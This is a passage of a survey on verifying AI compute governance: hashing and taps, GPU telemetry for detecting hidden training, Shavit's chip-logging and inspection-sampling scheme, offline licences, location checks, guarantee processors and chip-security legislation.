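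A console could send staged video to a glass box, but the tap is harder to fool because it takes its copy straight from the cable. Cankaya and colleagues would use optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that divert some of the light in a fibre, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. The two sides would jointly produce any random numbers the system needs. In the usual method, each side picks a secret number and sends the other its hash, then both reveal their numbers and add them. Neither can steer the total, because each must choose its number before seeing the other's.

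Hashes would not stop an owner from hiding messages in the timing of the traffic or in the address labels on each packet, so a gateway device would remove these hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Even a perfect gateway would cover only the cables, so somebody would still have to stop people from carrying storage drives out of the building.

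| Proposal | What it checks | What the owner keeps | What inspectors hold | How they test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud and Altmann | Attacks by remotely operated weapons | Video, commands and identities | Hashes and times | Compare hashes, and times from two boxes |
| Mittelsteadt | Software inside a weapon | The code | A hash of the code they inspected | Hash the code again |
| Shavit | Large training runs | Data, settings and checkpoints | Hashes of the record | Repeat part of the training |
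| Cankaya and colleagues | Traffic in and out of a data centre | The original data | Hashes from the taps | Examine the original data in a secure facility |

Hashing has also become more practical for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that splits a block of weights into chunks, has the GPU hash all the chunks at once, and then hashes the list of results:

H(X) = H(h₀ || h₁ || … || hₘ₋₁)

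Here h₀ to hₘ₋₁ are the hashes of the chunks, and || means joining them end to end. Splitting a gigabyte into one-megabyte chunks gives 1,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the last step hashes only 32 kilobytes. Changing any weight, or swapping two chunks, changes the final hash.

According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident or trustworthy way of monitoring their use, and Nvidia's confidential computing is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks.

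### Watching chips from outside

Researchers have tried Mittelsteadt's dictionary on GPUs, mainly for computer security. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares signals from a running GPU with a reference model of the signals the program should produce. It detected four kinds of attack on two Nvidia GPUs with high accuracy, but the built-in counters it relied on took readings too rarely to catch very short operations.

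A regulator usually doesn't know in advance what a chip should be running. Nuclear inspectors who have a reference warhead can compare its radiation with that of the warhead they are inspecting. Without one, they can still check for a general property, such as the presence of plutonium. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which cites a review of these methods, uses recordings of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, answered queries and ran unrelated programs. In some recordings, the chip was secretly training when it was supposed to be answering queries.

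Chips training a model pause together to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in unison, while the power used to answer queries depends on when customers send them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft's data centres that found systematic differences between the two patterns. It also describes a system that recognised query-answering programs with 87% to 93% accuracy, but with an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours. The paper's own method avoids this overhead.

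A government could cheat by disguising the pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a developer could run its chips at a lower rate to make training look like answering queries. This might double the time or the number of chips needed, which a determined state could well accept. One remedy would be to let inspectors see the code temporarily, so they could learn what each kind of work looks like on those chips and recognise it elsewhere. This resembles Mittelsteadt's plan to inspect first and monitor afterwards.

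Baker and his co-authors would have a developer declare what its chips did, then use sensors to measure quantities such as power use and check whether the declared work accounts for all of the computing. Measurement error could hide small violations. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 5% error could hide the work of 500 chips, which at 40% utilisation could do about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a hundred days, roughly half of what training DeepSeek's V3 took. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) is about the limits of this approach. Baker and his co-authors say the sensors, and the sealed enclosures to protect them, still need development.

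*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, treats power, heat and network traffic only as clues. It would station inspectors permanently in declared data centres, and cites the existing rule that American slaughterhouses may operate only with a government inspector present.

### Chip inspections and the return to weapons

In data centres nobody needs to ask whether AI chips are present. Inspectors would instead want to know whether the chips are genuine and whether anyone has tampered with them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose taking perhaps one in every thousand finished devices for detailed testing, including images of the circuits. If a factory had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

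1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 100 compromised devices, the chance of escaping detection would be only about 10%. This might be enough protection against secretly training a large model, which would need many altered chips, but not against stealing a model, which would need only one.

Aarne and Petrie also apply chip-based guarantees to the weapons that Gubrud, Altmann and Mittelsteadt wrote about. A drone with a powerful AI chip might be able to prove what rules its software follows, or the chip might enforce those rules. They call this speculative. A country at war could replace the chip with an unrestricted one, and nobody has worked out how to show a rival that the chip is properly built into the drone without revealing too much about the rest of the drone. It would also be hard to make a civilian chip lock itself when somebody put it to military use, because the chip could not easily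 detect whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

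## How the proposals of 2023 and after used the earlier ideas

In March 2023 Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, combined hashed training records, secure hardware and inspections into one system for checking AI training. Jia and colleagues had given developers a way to prove that a training run took place, but a government worried about dangerous models also needs to find out about runs that a developer does not disclose. Shavit proposed that chips keep traces of whatever they train, which their owner would then have to explain.

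### Shavit's design

The system has four parts:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies its part of the model's weights to the owner's storage, and saves a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run, containing the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives the verifier hashes of it.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a list of everything the owner has, read the saved hashes, and ask for the transcript behind each one.
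4. Governments follow new chips from the factory to the buyer to keep that list complete.

The pauses have to be random because an owner who knew when the next one was coming could load fake weights just before it. The firmware can save the hash in on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, which suits a data centre with no internet connection. Or the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server the verifier trusts, and wait for a reply before resuming work.

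A chip's part of a large model is a list of millions or billions of numbers that a different training run is extremely unlikely to reproduce. To show which training run produced a hash, the owner gives the original weights and the matching transcript to the neutral cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks that the files match their hashes, repeats a stretch of the training, and compares the result with the weights from the chip. If they match, it can also test the finished model or search the data for forbidden material. The verifier receives only the results of these checks.

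Inspectors would have to examine the chips in person because, as Shavit accepted, an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Inspectors would check each chip's serial number to make sure that the owner had not secretly resold it, then read its log and look for signs of tampering. Owners who did not want inspectors in their buildings could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

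Shavit's plan for a list of chips relied on the small number of factories that could make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the kind that AI training needs. An international body would count the chips these factories made and record each chip's owner, including any later buyer.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a company with a million chips secretly trains a model on 1,000 of them. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 99.9% chance of missing the run. After *s* picks, the chance of having missed it every time is 0.999ˢ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips, that has to fall to 5%:

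s = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

About 3,000 chips are therefore enough. The number depends on the proportion of chips in the secret run, so it would be the same for a company that used 10,000 of its ten million chips.

Shavit's formula also allows for chips that took part in the run but happened not to save a hash. For a run lasting one inspection period, it is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

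where *p* is the chance of detection the verifier wants, *q* is the proportion of chips in the secret run, *f* is the average number of hashes each chip saves per day, and *T* is the length of the period in days. With one hash every ten days and a 30-day period, about 95% of the chips in the run would have saved something. That raises the 3,000 in the example to about 3,150.

For several training runs, Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, assuming chips as fast as the H100. Two of the runs are projections scaled up from Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind model named in the paper's title.

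| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM, a 2022 Google model | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large training runs are much easier to catch because they need more chips. To catch runs the size of GPT-3, inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of a quarter of all the chips every year.

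Shavit then considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. But 1,000 chips a year is about four every working day, which seems fast for someone looking for tampering by a government's best engineers.

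An owner can't do much to improve these odds. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to check one of them, but gives the inspectors more rounds. Even when Shavit stretched the run to a hundred times its length, the chance of detection fell by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips raises the chance of detection. Owners would do better to cheat together. A government could order several companies to lend a few chips each, and a verifier who checked only one company would probably find nothing. The verifier would have to treat all the companies as a single owner, which takes many more inspections.

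The calculation can also miss runs just above the legal limit. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, weights saved during the first 10²⁵ operations of a longer run look the same as those from a legal run that stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit, though a verifier could avoid this problem by using half the real limit in the calculation.

### What Shavit borrowed

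The training transcript in Shavit's proposal comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme that other researchers had already fooled. Shavit cites two of their papers. The new setting is harder because a cheating developer knows the real training record and might use twice the original computing to fake another. One of Shavit's suggestions was for the chip to log a hash of the settings and data at the start of the run, so that the developer would commit to a record before knowing what the weights would be when the chip next paused. Choi and colleagues built on this idea of committing in advance a few months later.

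The methods for making the log trustworthy came from commercial computer security. The chip has to accept only signed firmware and refuse to return to older versions that don't keep a log. Shavit recommends open designs for the root of trust, so that suspicious governments can look for back doors, and names two existing projects: OpenTitan, which Google started, and Caliptra, which Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed to use. The firmware also has to know which part of the memory holds the weights. One way to guarantee this, borrowed from the iPhone, is to run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed, as Apple does with apps.

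Shavit took the combination of inspections and secrecy from arms control. The paper compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, and notes that Russia let Americans make random inspections of its missiles in return for the same right. Shavit took the idea of monitoring chip factories the way inspectors monitor nuclear plants from Baker's study, which had not yet been published. The paper also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

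The link between a chip and a training run seems to be new. A signed count, like the one Brundage and colleagues' auditors might have wanted, records how much computation a chip did, and a proof-of-learning log describes one run that the developer chose to reveal. A saved piece of the weights is evidence of a run even if the developer never mentions it. The sampling calculation matters almost as much, because it gave governments an estimate of the number of inspectors to debate.

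Shavit acknowledges a large gap in the design. AI chips also run climate models and other programs unrelated to machine learning, and the firmware had no reliable way to distinguish them. Until somebody found one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the system, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold also lacked the necessary features. The scheme depends on the owner's continuing consent as well, because the chips keep a log but never block any work.

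### *Secure, Governable Chips* and the RAND paper

The CNAS report of January 2024 focused mainly on the chips that smugglers were already taking to China, rather than on a future treaty. It added a way to block chips from working. A "security module" on every high-performance data-centre chip would block it unless its firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip had a current operating licence. The report compares this licence to the key that unlocks paid software.

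CNAS still included verification in its plan, relying on secure enclaves and citing surveys of confidential computing. It also suggested that a developer could apply the method of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud to prove which dataset it had used, so the report drew indirectly on proof-of-learning.

CNAS proposed introducing the mechanisms in stages. Exported chips could soon get a simple licence check through a firmware update. Later chips would be tamper-evident, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Eventually chips would be tamper-proof, so fewer visits would be needed. Shavit had assumed that inspectors would always be needed. In return for the work, the Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to export markets.

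Ten days later the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, including Lennart Heim. Its subtitle refers to exempting chips from export controls, a subject on which the Commerce Department had asked for proposals three months earlier. In a December 2024 paper, CNAS credits Kulp and colleagues with the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms", though Heim had already used it in talks. The CNAS paper also lists an older discussion of the idea, *Digitizing Export Controls* (December 2021), by William Reinsch and Emily Benson of CSIS. So some people in Washington were interested in technology for enforcing export rules before the restrictions of October 2022.

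Kulp and colleagues concentrated on two mechanisms, offline licences and "fixed sets" of chips.

### Offline licences

A chip with an offline licence does not need a connection to anybody while it works. In the version that Petrie proposed in 2025, as Ansari describes it, every licence-checking block on the chip has the authority's public key in permanent memory and a circuit that generates random numbers. The process might go like this:

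1. The chip produces a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority checks its records and signs a licence that contains the random number and an allowance of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds the allowance to its balance.
4. The balance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows down.

Because of the random number, an owner can't use the same licence twice or move it to another chip. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 10²¹ operations in a month, so a licence for that amount would last about a month in ordinary use. Somebody who smuggled the chip on the day the licence arrived could use it for that long. Smaller licences would shorten that time but mean more paperwork for everyone else, and a company with 100,000 chips would already need 100,000 licences a month.

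An allowance could also expire after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of operations, but then the chip would need a clock that its owner could not slow down.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued that existing chips could support a basic version within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need firmware verification, protection against reverting to older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. The first two were also on Shavit's list. Without the secure memory, unplugging a chip would erase its balance, making the system easy to get around.

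Heim had wondered in 2021 about turning off AI hardware remotely. An offline licence has a similar effect, but the chip stops if nobody renews its permission, so nobody has to send it an order. CNAS said that it did not support a remote switch and that issuing a licence might require several parties to agree. This may not reassure buyers much, because a government can shut down a data centre within weeks by refusing to renew a licence.

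### Limits on linking chips together

A fixed set limits how many chips can exchange data quickly, which matters much more for training a large model than for many other jobs. Chips inside a set would have their usual fast connections, but their connections to anything outside it would be much slower.

If a set could hold 256 H100s, for instance, they would take about three years to do 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, and more than 30 years to do 10²⁶. A hospital or a university could still use them for most of its work. The October 2022 export rule was cruder. The H800s that Nvidia made to comply with it had slower connections between all chips, including those in the same server, and DeepSeek was still able to train V3 on them. CNAS, which calls the fixed set "bandwidth bottlenecking", wanted exporters to be able to change the size of the set later, as training methods changed.

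Shavit had written in a footnote that some chips, such as those for teaching or small research projects, would have to be exempt from logging, and that restricting how they connected might keep people from using them for large training runs. The footnote did not include a way for a verifier to confirm the restriction.

The main threat to fixed sets is progress by Prime Intellect and others in training over slow connections. A licence for a set number of operations doesn't have this weakness, because the chip uses up its allowance wherever the other chips in the training run are.

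### Location checks

The basic method for checking a chip's location comes from outside AI governance. In 1993 the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum described "distance-bounding" protocols, which time a signed reply to show that a device is nearby and that nobody is relaying its messages from elsewhere. Location checks use the same method over hundreds of kilometres, and the chip signs the reply with its attestation key.

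A server in Singapore could have kept checking the 2,400 chips that a smuggler showed inspectors in Malaysia before sending them to China. A chip that replied within 12 milliseconds could be no more than 1,800 kilometres away, and the nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a legitimate chip would have to be within about 1,200 kilometres to reply in time, and closer if the cable takes a detour. Chips in southern Malaysia would pass easily. The method therefore needs enough servers that every legitimate customer is near one.

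Location checks are probably the easiest of these mechanisms to introduce. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to develop, and says Nvidia's attestation software for the H100 might already have the core functions. The check reveals little about a customer because it gives only a maximum distance and no information about what the chip is doing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that it could also give honest owners a cheap way to show that their chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer.

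CNAS suggested an incentive for countries with a high risk of smuggling, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department would normally approve exports of chips that had secure location checks and normally refuse those that did not. This would give buyers a reason to accept the restriction, which the Clipper chip never did.

A location check alone can only signal that something is wrong. A chip that stops replying might have been smuggled, or its owner might have unplugged it. CNAS therefore suggested linking the check to offline licences, so that the authority would renew a licence only after verifying the chip's location.

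### A separate guarantee processor

Each of these mechanisms enforces a particular kind of rule. In July 2024, the *flex HEGs memo* called for a processor beside the AI chip that could enforce almost any rule about computing. The memo said that nobody should be able to get around the processor's checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device, and that the people in charge should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

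The first condition is close to the conclusion the Livermore engineers reached about nuclear weapons in 1961. The sealed devices that banks use to protect their cryptographic keys also provide a commercial model. A US standard, FIPS 140-3, sets four security levels for such devices, and those at the highest level must erase their secrets if somebody tries to break through the casing. CNAS recommended building on that standard. An AI chip would be harder to seal than a bank's device, because it gives off several hundred watts of heat and needs fast connections to neighbouring chips.

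The second condition responds to the problem that a rule written into silicon, such as a limit of 10²⁵ operations, may be out of date before the chips that enforce it wear out. The authorities could send a guarantee processor a signed update that raised the limit or added a test. This power is very close to what Stallman warned about in 2002, and it is why Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a quorum to approve each change.

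In August 2024, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a proposal for FlexHEG mechanisms, in which the processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Onni Aarne had co-written the CNAS report, and James Petrie had designed the firmware licence. Their two co-authors, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The report recommended OpenTitan and Caliptra, the same open projects that Shavit had named, as starting points for the processor.

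*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a guarantee processor could extend attestation. An ordinary enclave can sign a statement about what a chip is running or has run. Because a guarantee processor can block instructions, it could also sign a commitment about what the chip will do in future. Two governments could, for example, show each other that their chips would not take part in a training run above 10²⁶ operations until the model had passed an agreed safety test. Since thousands of chips share each run, their processors would have to exchange signed totals and ensure that no work was counted twice.

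If it worked, such a system would need far fewer inspections than Shavit's, but it depends much more on the hardware being secure. In Shavit's system, inspectors have a chance of finding a compromised chip, and they can also use the transcript to catch a lie. A guarantee processor relies mostly on its enclosure for protection, and nobody has yet shown that an enclosure for a data-centre chip can keep out a government that has years to work on it.

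### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale taken from engineering. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems, "near-term" ones need only ordinary engineering, "requires R&D" ones are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table lists the ratings of the five monitoring mechanisms, each beside an earlier idea that resembles it.

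| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Similar earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Anderljung and Carlier on what cloud companies can see (2021) |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable if customers cooperate, near-term if they try to hide it | Mittelsteadt's dictionary of signals (2021) |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Anderljung and Carlier's comparison with banks (2021) |
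| Monitoring of electricity use | Currently deployable for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI | Heim on the power and cooling of supercomputers (2021) |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Brundage and colleagues' detailed accounts of computing (2020) |

Only the last of these needs a new function in the chip, and it is the least ready. The software for recognising training has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

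Ansari reviewed writing on compute governance from 2022 to 2026. Most of the works in the right-hand column fall outside that period, so the review can't show whether they influenced later proposals. It does include other work by some of the same people. For example, Ansari discusses a proposal by Haydn Belfield, one of the five people who led the 2020 report, for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another proposal combines offline licences, chip registers and a cap on operations that halts the chip automatically.

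Ansari also worries about timing. Hardware controls are practical while a few companies in a few countries make all the advanced chips. On the CNAS estimates, developing the missing mechanisms and getting them into enough data centres would take five and a half to eight years, and Ansari thinks manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. A mechanism that arrives after China can make its own advanced chips in large numbers would cover only part of the world's supply.

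By early December 2026, secure enclaves and remote attestation were on sale in data-centre GPUs, while offline licences, fixed sets and guarantee processors for AI chips were still proposals. Location checks had made the most progress towards becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March, and Newsroom America reported in November that it and two other chip-security bills might go into the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose signals that show a chip's location, but it could also choose "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners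 could move or replace chips before a visit they expected. Similarly, the 3,000 inspections in Shavit's calculation give a 95% chance of success only if the owner cannot predict which chips the inspectors will ask to see.
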